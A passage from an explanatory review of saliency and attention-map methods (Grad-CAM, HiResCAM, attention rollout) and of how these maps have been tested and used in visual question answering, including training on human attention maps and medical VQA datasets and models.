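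To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly better with the objects in photographs, scoring 31.8 against 29.1 on the ResNet version. Online workers judged them bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin do not count these results in Grad-CAM's favour, because if a model recognizes trains by the tracks, a faithful map will overlap poorly with the train, as with the chest tube and the pneumothorax.

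They also show chest CT scans in which a model had predicted lung abnormalities. The HiResCAM maps highlighted the lungs, whereas the Grad-CAM maps for the same predictions highlighted the heart and body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might wrongly conclude that the model had learned a shortcut. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens.

### Localization and occlusion

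The objection about trains and tracks also applies to one of the main tests in the original Grad-CAM work. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest hot region of each map and compared it with the object's true position on ImageNet. With one guess per image, the error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, 57.2% for CAM, and 61.1% for an older method based on pixel gradients. With five guesses, CAM had a slightly lower error than Grad-CAM, 45.1% against 46.4%.

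A guess counts as correct only if both the label and the box are right. CAM's network got 33.4% of the labels wrong because its final layers had been changed, compared with 30.4% for the unmodified VGG-16 that Grad-CAM used. Among the images with the right label, the box was also right in about 62% of cases for Grad-CAM and 64% for CAM. Grad-CAM's small lead with one guess therefore comes from leaving the classifier intact, which is a practical advantage but not evidence that its maps are better.

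Their test of faithfulness used occlusion. They covered one patch of the image at a time, ran the model again, and recorded how much the score of the class fell. The result is a heatmap made by direct experiment, but it takes a separate run for every patch, whereas Grad-CAM needs one run forward and part of one backward. Selvaraju and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between the occlusion maps and the output of each method, averaged over 2,510 photographs:

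| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

The Grad-CAM paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods. The ranking of the methods supports this, but Grad-CAM's correlation with the effect of covering patches of the image is weak (0.254), so the heatmap is a rough guide to which parts of the image mattered.

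Occlusion itself may cause part of the disagreement. A photograph with a square missing is unlike the training images, and the size of the square affects the reference map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 gave a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps, but the best-looking map is not necessarily the most accurate.

For these reasons, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports both localization and faithfulness scores for its newer variant, whose gradient weights vary by location. It measures faithfulness by deleting or inserting parts of the image. The paper also includes another check, because a method can score well on both and still depend very little on the model it is meant to explain.

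### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced that check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They had noticed that an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any model, produces pictures very similar to some popular saliency maps. Such an outline can look like a good explanation because the objects in the picture are usually relevant to the label.

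Their main test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remain. At each stage, they recompute the heatmap and compare it with the original. If the map hardly changes, it shows little about what the network learned. In another test, they train a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorized them, then compare its maps with those of a properly trained network. In their example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, an explanation that stays the same after such training cannot show how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

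Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM failed this test even though it had the highest correlation with occlusion in the table above. The detail that makes its pictures attractive comes from guided backpropagation, which behaves much like an edge detector.

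Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues used several. On one of them, which compares the local structure of two pictures, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that photographs in ImageNet mostly show one object in the centre. A random network may respond to that object because nothing else is there, so the maps before and after scrambling would look alike even for a good method. They therefore joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso with the trained network but marked both objects with a random one, so it passes this version of the test.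 Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues raised two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). First, a map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it never resembles its earlier version. The test therefore favours noisy methods such as plain gradients, which did worse than guided backpropagation when the researchers tested both by occlusion. Second, scrambling the upper layers changes the network's output less than one might expect, because strong activations in the untouched lower layers still tend to dominate it. When the researchers randomized one late layer of a ResNet, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the old ones, because most of the signal bypassed that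 layer through a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. A faithful map should then also change little. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

Their argument fits how Grad-CAM works, because scrambling the upper layers changes the weights αₖ but not the feature maps Fₖ. The new heatmap therefore combines the same feature maps in different proportions. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports that, in a network that recognizes crop diseases, Grad-CAM's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals after the classifier at the top was randomized. Randomizing the deeper parts of the network as well, down to its first layers, lowered this figure to 0.15–0.18. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, still had a correlation of 0.75 after the classifier was randomized,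 although it had passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the published evidence from such tests and rates the Grad-CAM family as partial or dependent on the variant, and HiResCAM as a pass. It adds that results vary with the implementation, the network and the dataset. Grad-CAM clearly depends on the model to some extent, whereas guided backpropagation often does not. But a method can pass the test and still produce a map that is wrong about which parts mattered. In the 2 by 2 example, different weights would produce a different map, which could still have the wrong sign.

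### Gradients in transformers

A transformer has no final stack of convolutional feature maps, but it does have attention maps, which can take their place. Chefer, Gur and Wolf worked this out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). An older method called rollout averages the attention maps of all heads in each layer and multiplies the results across layers to follow information from the image patches to the output. Rollout gives the same map whatever class one wants to explain, because no class score enters the calculation. Chefer and colleagues add the class in each layer b:

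Āᵦ = I + mean over heads of max(0, Gᵦ ⊙ Rᵦ)

C = Ā₁·Ā₂·…

Here Gᵦ contains the gradient of the chosen score with respect to each attention weight, and Rᵦ contains a relevance value for each weight. To find the relevance values, the method passes the score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer according to their contributions. The identity matrix I accounts for the skip connections, through which each token keeps its own content. The matrix C has one row per token, and the row for the classification token becomes the heatmap.

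Like Grad-CAM, the method weights an internal map by gradients and sets negative values in the result to zero. However, it multiplies entry by entry, as HiResCAM does, so a gradient from one part of the image does not affect another part.

A simpler version replaces Rᵦ with the attention weights and shows why gradients help with bright but nearly empty regions. The gradient for an attention weight depends on the content that the weight multiplies, so if that content is close to zero, the gradient is too. In the earlier example, regions A, B and C had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the answer's score rises one for one with the first number of the weighted sum. Weight times gradient is then 0.02 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.06 for C. Region A was by far the brightest on the attention map and is now the faintest. A's large weight also leaves less for B and C, but the calculation misses this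 effect because each gradient measures how the score changes when one weight changes and the others stay fixed.

Chefer and colleagues later extended the method to models that take images and text together, according to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026). In these models, relevance must also pass through the attention between words and image patches. In principle, the extended method can show which parts of the image support a given word of the answer, as in the fire hydrant example.

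The evidence that these maps are faithful is limited. Chefer and colleagues report a clear advantage over earlier methods in tests that removed image patches in order of relevance and in tests of overlap with objects, though Draelos and Carin's objection applies again to the overlap tests. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied the scrambling test to a transformer for medical images. One method it tested, a gradient-weighted form of rollout, had done well when patches were removed. After scrambling, this method's maps were almost identical to the originals by cosine similarity, which compares two maps as lists of numbers, but the ranking of the patches and the choice of the top ones changed.

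According to the paper, cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values, because any two of them look alike by this measure. For another kind of map, built into the model, the cosine similarity after scrambling was 0.963, yet the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 11%, about as much as expected by chance. Because of these mixed results, the paper treats gradient-weighted rollout's good scores in the patch tests with caution.

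## Do models that answer questions look where people look?

The tests of Grad-CAM and attention maps described so far compare a map with the model's behaviour or with the outline of an object. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) instead collected data on which parts of a picture people need to see to answer a particular question. They used photographs from the VQA dataset and compared the data with the maps of attention-based models.

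### Sharpening a blurred photograph

Das and colleagues showed online workers a blurred photograph and a question. A worker could gradually sharpen any area by rubbing the mouse over it, and the record of the sharpened areas became the human attention map.

Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers had to type in the answer without being told it, and they often stopped sharpening too early. For example, a worker asked how many players are visible might sharpen two players, answer "2" and never find the third. In the second version, workers saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while still allowing someone else to answer. In the third, they also saw the original photograph. Other people then answered the questions using only the partly sharpened pictures. They answered 75.2% correctly with pictures from the first version, 78.7% with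 those from the second and 71.2% with those from the third. People answered 80.0% correctly with the original photographs, so the maps from the second version leave out little that a person needs.

The resulting dataset, VQA-HAT, covers 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions. Its maps show what people chose to reveal to others, not recorded eye movements. In most cases, these people probably already knew the answer.

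To compare a model with people, Das and colleagues shrank both maps to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells by weight and computed the correlation between the two rankings. This correlation doesn't depend on how sharply a map is peaked. They tested the stacked attention network, the three maps of Lu and colleagues' co-attention model, and a saliency model, which doesn't receive the question and predicts where people's eyes rest when they look freely at a photograph for three seconds.

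| Map compared with the human map | All validation questions | After removing centre-biased human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, word level | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-attention, phrase level | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model without the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | – |

On the full set, the saliency model agreed with people almost twice as well as any model that had the question.

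### The middle of the picture

This result is less damning than it looks, because important objects tend to be near the centre of a photograph, and the people who wrote the questions were looking at the photographs and probably asked about those objects. Das and colleagues made an artificial map that favours the centre of every picture. It uses neither the image nor the question, yet its correlation with the human maps was 0.458, higher than any VQA model's. Its correlation with the saliency maps was 0.877, so the saliency model resembles people mostly because both favour the centre.

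Das and colleagues then removed every human map that correlated positively with the central map. In the remaining maps, people mostly sharpened places away from the centre. The saliency model still favours the centre, so its correlation becomes slightly negative. The VQA models also lose most of their agreement with people, but they still put some weight on the object relevant to the question, wherever it is, so the ranking reverses and they come out ahead of the saliency model.

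The correction is harsh because it keeps only the questions for which the centre is a bad guess, rather than subtracting the effect of the centre from each comparison. It therefore penalizes any map with a central tendency, even if that tendency is right for most photographs. The remaining agreement is also small, and the stacked attention network's 0.038 is only about three standard errors above zero. The co-attention model's question-level map does best on both sets. It is also the map that mattered most to that model's accuracy when Lu and colleagues replaced the learned weights with uniform ones. So there seems to be a little question-dependent agreement with people.

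### Comparing Grad-CAM with attention

In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues tested a VQA model without an attention mechanism on the same 1,374 questions. Its Grad-CAM maps correlated with the human maps at 0.136, where random maps would score zero. They were surprised that the model agreed with people at all, because nobody had taught it which regions matter. However, the artificial central map scored 0.458, which is a more demanding baseline than zero.

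The scores of 0.136 for Grad-CAM and 0.249 for the stacked attention network come from different models as well as different methods, so they don't show that attention maps are more human-like than Grad-CAM maps. A model without attention may draw on other parts of the image, in which case even a perfect explanation of it would score lower. A fair comparison of the methods needs both kinds of map from one model.

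Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tested how faithfully attention weights and gradient-based scores reflect what a model relies on. They used the model of Anderson and colleagues, which weights boxes around detected objects, and masked the boxes to see how much the score of the predicted answer changed. The model's attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with these changes, compared with 0.48 for importance scores computed from gradients, as in Grad-CAM. The gradients were the better guide to the model by this test, but gradient-based scores for a model of this kind showed no agreement with the human maps (a correlation of −0.09).

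A heatmap can be accurate without matching where people look. If a model answers "tennis" because of the question's wording, or recognises skiing by the snow, a map that matched the human one would misrepresent how the model reached its answer, as in the chest tube example.

A map can differ from the human one and still be correct. Das and colleagues point out that any region that includes the cat is enough to answer which animal is in the picture, and that people could probably still answer if someone blacked out random pixels of it. Two people's maps for the same question correlate at only 0.623. Disagreement with people is a good reason to investigate a model, but it can't show whether the model, the map or neither is at fault.

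### A test that punishes the language prior

If models use the wrong parts of an image, human maps might teach them to use the right ones. To test this, researchers needed a benchmark on which a model could not do well by relying on the language prior, and most chose VQA-CP ("changing priors"), from *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*.

VQA-CP contains the same photographs and questions as the VQA data but splits them differently between training and test sets. Questions with the same opening words and the same answer, such as those that begin "What color is the" and have the answer "white", all go into the same set. In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

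The stacked attention network's accuracy fell from 52.0% on VQA v2 to 25.0% on VQA-CP v2, and a question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 16.0%. A baseline that always gave the most common training answer for the question's opening words scored 8.8% on VQA-CP v2. It would have scored zero if the workers who supplied the answers had always agreed.

Because the training prior is misleading on VQA-CP, a model can improve its score by unlearning the prior, even if it gets no better at using the image.

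### Two ways to train on human maps

The method in *Taking a HINT* is called HINT, for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning. It gives every detected box r two scores:

s(r) = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

g(r) = sum of the entries of ∂y/∂vᵣ

Here E_in and E_out are the average values of the human map inside and outside the box, y is the model's score for the correct answer, and vᵣ is the feature vector of the box. The first score measures the box's importance to people, and the second its importance to the model. The scales are not comparable, so HINT only compares the order of the boxes:

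loss = sum of |g(r′) − g(r)| over misordered pairs + λ · (ordinary answer loss)

Suppose the human map ranks a bat above the crowd, but g is 0.2 for the bat and 0.5 for the crowd. This pair adds 0.3 to the loss, and training pushes the two values towards the human order. The weight λ preserves the model's ability to answer questions during this training. Because g is itself a gradient, training differentiates it again, which changes every layer that affects the answer.

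HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7% and on the ordinary VQA data from 62.9% to 63.4%, using human maps for only about 6% of the data. The correlation with human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18. Applying the same ranking loss to the attention weights did not improve accuracy on VQA-CP (39.4%). Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to the layers after the attention step, which can still ignore the image even if the weights fall on the right boxes.

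Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model may also use the right region to support a wrong answer. In one example, their baseline model was asked what a man was eating. It answered "hot dog", the more common answer in training, even though the box that most influenced this answer contained the banana he was eating. By their measure, something similar happened on 35.5% of the test questions.

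Their method, SCR, starts from a set of six boxes that probably contains the important object. One part of its loss requires that the correct answer be at least as sensitive to some box in this set as to any box outside it. It does not ask the model to reproduce the full human ranking. The other part takes the box to which the correct answer is most sensitive, here the banana, and looks at up to five wrong answers that the model prefers to the correct one:

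loss = sum of w(a) · [S(a, banana) − S(correct answer, banana)] over the wrong answers a

S is the sensitivity of an answer to the box, again a sum of gradients. The weight w(a) is small for near-synonyms, so the penalty for answering "cow" instead of "cattle" is small.

SCR reached 49.2% on VQA-CP with the VQA-HAT maps and 49.5% with boxes chosen from people's written explanations, up from 39.7%. The error in the hot dog example became less common, occurring on about 20% of questions.

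Two details in these results might have raised suspicion. First, SCR still reached 48.5% when Wu and Mooney used no human explanations and chose the boxes only by matching nouns in the question and answer. Second, most of the improvement came from yes-or-no questions. HINT raised accuracy on these from 45.2% to 67.3%, while accuracy on number questions, which require finding every relevant object, fell from 12.0% to 10.6%.

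### Training on the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the control experiment that was missing. They trained HINT and SCR again, first with the human cues and then with deliberately bad ones. "Irrelevant" cues reverse the human scores, so that the least important boxes count as the most important. Random cues are arbitrary numbers, either fixed at the start or drawn afresh on every pass through the training data. The accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

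| Cues | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

Whether the model learned to favour the boxes from human, irrelevant or random cues made no statistically significant difference to test accuracy. The versions also largely succeeded and failed on the same questions. HINT with human cues and HINT with redrawn random cues were both right or both wrong on 91.9% of the test, compared with 83.6% for HINT with human cues and the baseline.

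Shrestha and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularization, any constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. This fits the last two columns of the table, where every version did worse than the baseline on the training data. The extra loss makes it harder for the model to learn the training answers, including the prior, and a weaker prior raises the score on VQA-CP. On the ordinary VQA data, where the prior still helps at test time, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Shrestha and colleagues could reproduce the small improvement in the original HINT paper only by continuing to train on all questions, including those without human maps.

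They tested the explanation directly by replacing HINT with an extra loss that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. This loss contains no information about the image. Applied to just 1% of the training questions, it gave 48.9% on VQA-CP, similar to HINT and SCR.

The account also explains why yes-or-no questions improved most. "No" is the more frequent answer in the VQA-CP training data and "yes" in the test data, so a model less biased toward "no" gets more of them right. HINT scored about 67% on these questions with random cues and 65.2% with human cues.

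Shrestha and colleagues also measured how many correct answers were properly grounded, meaning that the box with the most influence on the answer was among the three most relevant according to people. The share was 29.8% for HINT and 19.8% for SCR. These figures are uncertain, since gradients are an imperfect measure of influence and people's maps are not the only valid ones. They were still higher than for the versions with bad cues, so the human maps did affect grounding, although that effect wasn't the source of the accuracy. HINT with human cues also had the highest correlation with the human maps, 0.10 compared with 0.01 for the baseline.

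This shows that a higher score on VQA-CP is no evidence that training on human maps worked, though I would not read it as proof that the maps are useless for training. A project that trains a medical model on radiologists' outlines would need the same control with random outlines. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) extends the criticism to nearly all published methods for VQA-CP, because their designers aimed specifically at its test set. The paper calls this a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

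### Human maps that do help

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) took up the challenge in *VisFIS* and included the random control from the start. Their method trains a model to do four things at once: give the right answer when it receives only the important boxes, assign nearly equal probability to all answers when it receives only the unimportant ones, give the unimportant boxes little weight in its gradients, and rank the boxes roughly as people do.

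They made new test sets with changed answer frequencies and, for the VQA-HAT data, left out yes-or-no and number questions. On these data the baseline scored 28.8%, VisFIS 31.2%, and VisFIS with random maps 27.5%. On computer-generated scenes, where the exact location of the relevant objects is known, the scores were 36.8%, 43.8% and 33.3% respectively. In both cases random maps made the model worse than no maps at all, so the human or exact maps clearly mattered. The objectives of HINT and SCR did not reliably improve on the best baseline on any of the three datasets, which supports Shrestha and colleagues.

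Oddly, the better model, VisFIS, did not have more human-like maps. On the computer-generated scenes, the correlation between importance scores and the correct regions was 0.23 for VisFIS and 0.29 for the baseline. To investigate, Ying and colleagues sorted about 4 million predictions by how faithful their explanations were. Among the most faithful explanations, the model's answer was right about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed best with the correct regions, and only about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among the unfaithful explanations, agreement had practically no relation to whether the answer was right. A sensible-looking heatmap is therefore a good sign that the answer is right only if there is already reason to think the heatmap is faithful.

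The earlier failures may instead have occurred because the models often lacked the relevant information to learn from. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, checked the boxes for questions from GQA, a dataset that records which objects each question is about. The detector had correctly recognised everything relevant for only 30% of the training questions. The usual method, which matches human maps to boxes by overlap alone, also marked 5.4 boxes per question as important when only 2.6 had the right content. A method like HINT may therefore have taught the model to rely on boxes in the right place with the wrong content.

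Reich and Schultz corrected the training inputs by adding the missing objects and repairing the wrong descriptions. They then tested the models on questions with changed answer frequencies for which the detector had found everything relevant:

| Training | Without maps | With VisFIS | With aligned attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual inputs | 55.9% | 57.6% | 55.3% |
| Corrected inputs | 62.5% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

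Even aligning the attention weights, which had failed in the HINT paper, now helped. But correcting the inputs improved accuracy about as much as adding VisFIS on top did, and correcting them requires someone to know the relevant objects in advance. On VQA-HAT, where the questions are less explicit about objects and the annotations are sparser, Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit.

### Changing the image to see if the answer follows

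Later that year, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) examined whether the tests require models to use the relevant objects. If a test did, models should get hardly any answers right without using them. On VQA-CP, however, the model of Anderson and colleagues answered 14% of the questions correctly with good grounding and another 36% correctly with bad grounding. Under 30% of its correct answers were therefore well grounded, close to what Shrestha and colleagues had found for HINT with a different measure. Three similar tests had the same problem.

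Their alternative keeps the question the same and changes the content of the image. In one example, where the correct answer is "cat", they rewrite the description of the relevant box so that it represents a dog, then a bird, and so on for up to ten animals. The answer should change each time. The model of Anderson and colleagues scored 40.1% on the original questions of this kind but only 16.3% on the altered ones. Only 3.7% of the altered questions were answered correctly with bad grounding, so guessing from the wording no longer works. After training with corrected inputs, the same model scored 64.4% on the altered questions but only 41.7% on the originals, so a test on the originals alone would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

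The boxes in this experiment contain word-based descriptions of objects, which are much easier to edit than pixels. It is harder to turn a cat into a dog in a real photograph, or to remove a pneumothorax from a radiograph without leaving other traces.

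## How were these methods adapted to medical images?

Researchers reused image networks, question encoders, attention layers and Grad-CAM for medical images with few changes, but getting enough data was harder. The original VQA dataset has about 614,000 questions about photographs, since almost anyone can write and answer questions about a street scene. Writing and answering questions about scans takes medical training, and VQA-RAD, a well-known early set of questions about radiology images, has about 3,000.

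The relevant detail in a scan can also be very small. Vu, Löfstedt and colleagues (2020), in *A Question-Centric Model for Visual Question Answering in Medical Imaging*, shrank photographs of the retina from 4,288 pixels wide to 448. A spot ten pixels wide, which could be an early sign of diabetic eye disease, becomes about one pixel wide. Canepa, Singh and Sowmya (2023), in *Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain*, observed that the questions in their dataset needed either a view of the whole image, as when someone asks which organ it shows, or a strong focus on a tiny part of it.

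Some common clinical questions don't suit a heatmap well. If the answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" is "no", the evidence is the normal appearance of the whole edge of the lung, so there is no single region to highlight. Questions about position and number require comparing places, but a heatmap only gives each place a score. Questions about side also cause a problem in training, because mirroring an image, a standard way to get an extra example, makes the answer "left" wrong.

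### VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA

Many medical VQA papers of the early 2020s reported accuracy on the same three datasets. The question counts below are those used in *Self-Supervised Vision-Language Pretraining for Medial Visual Question Answering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022).

| Dataset | Images | Questions | Origin of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (2018) | 315 X-ray, CT and MRI images from MedPix, an online archive | 3,064 | Clinicians wrote them |
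| PathVQA (2020) | About 5,000 pathology images from textbooks and an online library | 32,799 | Software generated them from captions |
| SLAKE (2021) | 642 X-ray, CT and MRI images from public collections | 14,028, in English and Chinese | Physicians annotated them |

VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA all contain both open-ended questions and closed-ended ones, which have a short list of possible answers such as "yes" and "no". The questions in VQA-RAD and SLAKE cover the type of scan, its plane, the organs in it, and the presence, position and size of abnormalities. About half of the PathVQA questions are yes/no questions, and most of the rest begin with words like "what" and "where".

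The VQA-RAD test set has only 451 questions, so an accuracy of about 77% has a standard error of two percentage points. Li and colleagues reported 76.8% in 2022, which is one or two questions better than the strongest earlier model's 76.5%.

Researchers still use these sets in training data and small experiments, but they now mostly test current models on much larger ones. ReXVQA covers chest radiographs and RadImageNet-VQA covers CT and MRI, while GEMeX and HEAL-MedVQA also record where in the image the evidence lies.

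### A model that emphasises the question

Vu and colleagues got around the shortage of questions by generating them from existing annotations. They used three collections in which experts had already marked lesions, tumours or surgical instruments. A program answers "are there microaneurysms in the fundus?" by checking whether the expert marked any pixels with that label, and it determines whether one kind of lesion is larger than another by comparing pixel counts. Other templates cover how many instruments are visible, or whether a finding lies inside a given square. They generated 220,000 questions from 516 retinal images, more than 400 per image, and a million from 2,532 frames of surgical video.

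Their model encodes the image with a ResNet and the question with a network pretrained on novels. It has four attention maps, or "glimpses", and joins the four weighted sums into one long image vector v. The question vector q then enters the fusion step squared:

f = W₃·[(W₁·q)² ⊙ (W₂·v)] + b

The vector f has one score per possible answer, W₁, W₂, W₃ and b are learned, and the square applies to each entry separately. Without the square, this is close to the entry-by-entry product of the 2015 VQA model. Vu and colleagues emphasised the question partly because question-only models do much better than image-only ones. That reason is slightly worrying, because the same pattern also describes a strong language prior. None of the nine models they compared answered without the image. The square raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on the retinal images.

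The accuracies in 2020, for the version they ranked highest, were:

| Dataset | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue under the microscope | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Retinal photographs | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Surgical instruments | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| VQA-Med (mixed radiology) | 58.8% | 60.3% |

In the first three datasets, the answer to at least 95% of the questions is yes, no or, occasionally, "undefined". On the breast tissue images, recall averaged over all possible answers was under 6%, so the model rarely gave the less common answers when they were correct. The split between training and test data may also have helped the model. Vu and colleagues write that they used 80% of the questions for training and 20% for testing. If they split the questions rather than the images, the model had already seen nearly every test image with hundreds of other questions.

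VQA-Med, a dataset built for a public competition in 2019, is harder. The model identified the type of scan 84% of the time but the abnormality only 7% of the time, out of 1,638 possible answers.

To show what attention contributed, Vu and colleagues displayed Grad-CAM maps for eight medical images and two photographs. Each image has three maps: one for the image network alone, one for the full model without attention, and one for the full model with attention. On two scans with the question "what organ system is imaged", the image network's map spread over the whole picture, the model without attention highlighted one region, and the model with attention highlighted four. They note that the model also uses four glimpses, and suggest that this may be why attention improves accuracy. But the number of bright spots might equally come from this design setting and have little to do with the anatomy.

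Another question was whether a grasper, a surgical instrument, was in the square from (0, 0) to (32, 32). With attention, the map highlighted both the top-left corner and the instrument, the two places one would need to compare. This is the paper's best example, because the corner is relevant only because of the question.

To its credit, the paper also shows failures. In one surgical frame, the model highlighted an important region but answered "hook" when the correct answer was "n.a.". However, the researchers judged all the maps by eye and do not explain how they picked the ten images. For most of the medical images, they had the expert outlines or boxes used to generate the questions, so they could have measured how much of each map fell inside them.

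Canepa and colleagues repeated part of this work on VQA-Med three years later. The stacked attention network scored 58%, slightly below the 60% they got by joining the image and question vectors end to end. Its attention maps were often nearly uniform or hid relevant parts of the image, and for questions about abnormalities they did not focus on any particular area. The researchers blame the small number of examples of each abnormality.

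Their Grad-CAM maps of the simpler model are more informative because they include mistakes. The model correctly described one image as gastrointestinal, but the map was brightest over some text in the bottom-left corner. Canepa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a shortcut. In another case, the model confused two similar disorders of the spine, although the map covered the right part of the spine. They take this as a sign that the model reasoned correctly but lacked training data. That interpretation is generous, because the map would look the same if the model had merely found the spine and guessed. They judged the maps themselves, using a handful of images.

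### Learning from captions first

The next group of models learned from captions before they saw any questions. Medical journals and archives contain a great many images with captions, and nobody has to write questions for them. The 2022 model of Li and colleagues, called M2I2, trained on about 83,000 such pairs with four exercises:

1. reconstruct patches missing from the image;
2. fill in words missing from the caption, with the help of the image;
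3. decide whether a caption belongs to an image;
4. give matching images and captions similar vectors, and mismatched ones different vectors.

The researchers then trained the model further on each question set. This pretraining raised accuracy from 57.1% to 73.7% on the VQA-RAD questions that clinicians had phrased freely, and from 36.6% to 61.8% on the open-ended questions within that group. The gains were smaller on the larger sets, at 5.0 points for PathVQA and 7.7 for SLAKE.

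A year later, the same group trained a successor, MUMC, on three caption collections with well over 300,000 image-caption pairs in total. They also added training tasks that compare different versions of the same image or text (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Masked Vision and Language Pre-training with Unimodal and Multimodal Contrastive Losses*).

| Model | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
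| M2I2 (2022) | 76.8% | 81.2% | 62.2% |
| MUMC (2023) | 79.2% | 84.9% | 65.1% |

On PathVQA, MUMC got 90.4% of the closed-ended questions right and 39.0% of the open-ended ones, a wide gap that the average doesn't show. The closed-ended score is hard to interpret without a baseline model given only the question.

Both models are transformers that use cross-attention to add information from the image to their representation of the words. To display this cross-attention, the researchers combined its weights with gradients, a method they call Grad-CAM. The simpler method of Chefer and colleagues is a common way to do this. Neither paper states which formula or layer was used, or which word of the answer the map explains, and each of these choices can change the map.

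Each paper shows four maps, all of them successes. In the 2022 paper, the map for "Are regions of the brain infarcted?" covered the dead tissue. For a question about which hemisphere contained the lesions, the map covered lesions on both sides and the model answered "bilateral". The 2023 paper has two similar infarct examples and a third brain scan with a lesion. No expert reviewed the maps, and no one compared them with a reference outline. M2I2 got almost a quarter of the VQA-RAD test questions wrong, and it would have helped to see maps for some of those.

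The infarct maps are plausible evidence that the model found the lesion. But on some kinds of MRI scan, a fresh infarct is by far the brightest area, so the model might focus on it whatever the question is. A map for "In what plane is this scan?" on the same image would help rule this out. To test the "bilateral" answer, one could paint over the lesion in one hemisphere and see whether the answer changes to "left" or "right".

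### What a map of the ribs can show

Both papers also include a chest radiograph with a question about whether it shows more than 12 ribs. The map highlights the ribs, and MUMC answers "yes". In 2022, Li and colleagues presented the example as a sign that M2I2 could attend to the ribs and understand the "greater than" sign in the question. In 2023, they presented it as an answer to a counting question.

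A correct "yes" to whether a chest radiograph shows more than 12 ribs is only weak evidence that a model can count them. People normally have 24 ribs, and an ordinary frontal chest radiograph shows well over 12, so "yes" is right for nearly every such image. A model could answer correctly without counting, either by recognising a chest radiograph or by having learned that questions of this form usually have the answer "yes".

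The heatmap can't show whether the model counted the ribs either. It gives each patch of the image one number, and it would look much the same if the model had only noticed that ribs were present or used them to tell a chest from an abdomen. To count ribs, a model needs some internal record that changes when one more rib appears, and a heatmap doesn't show that record. Its resolution is also poor for this purpose. Both models divide the image into patches 16 pixels wide, so a 384-pixel image has 24 rows of patches, and the front and back parts of the ribs cross one another within them.

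Changing the question or the image would be a better test. If the question asks whether there are more than 30 ribs, the answer should become "no". If the radiograph is cropped to eight ribs, the answer to the original question should also become "no", even though the heatmap may well still highlight the ribs. Neither paper reports such a test.

### From heatmaps to written rationales

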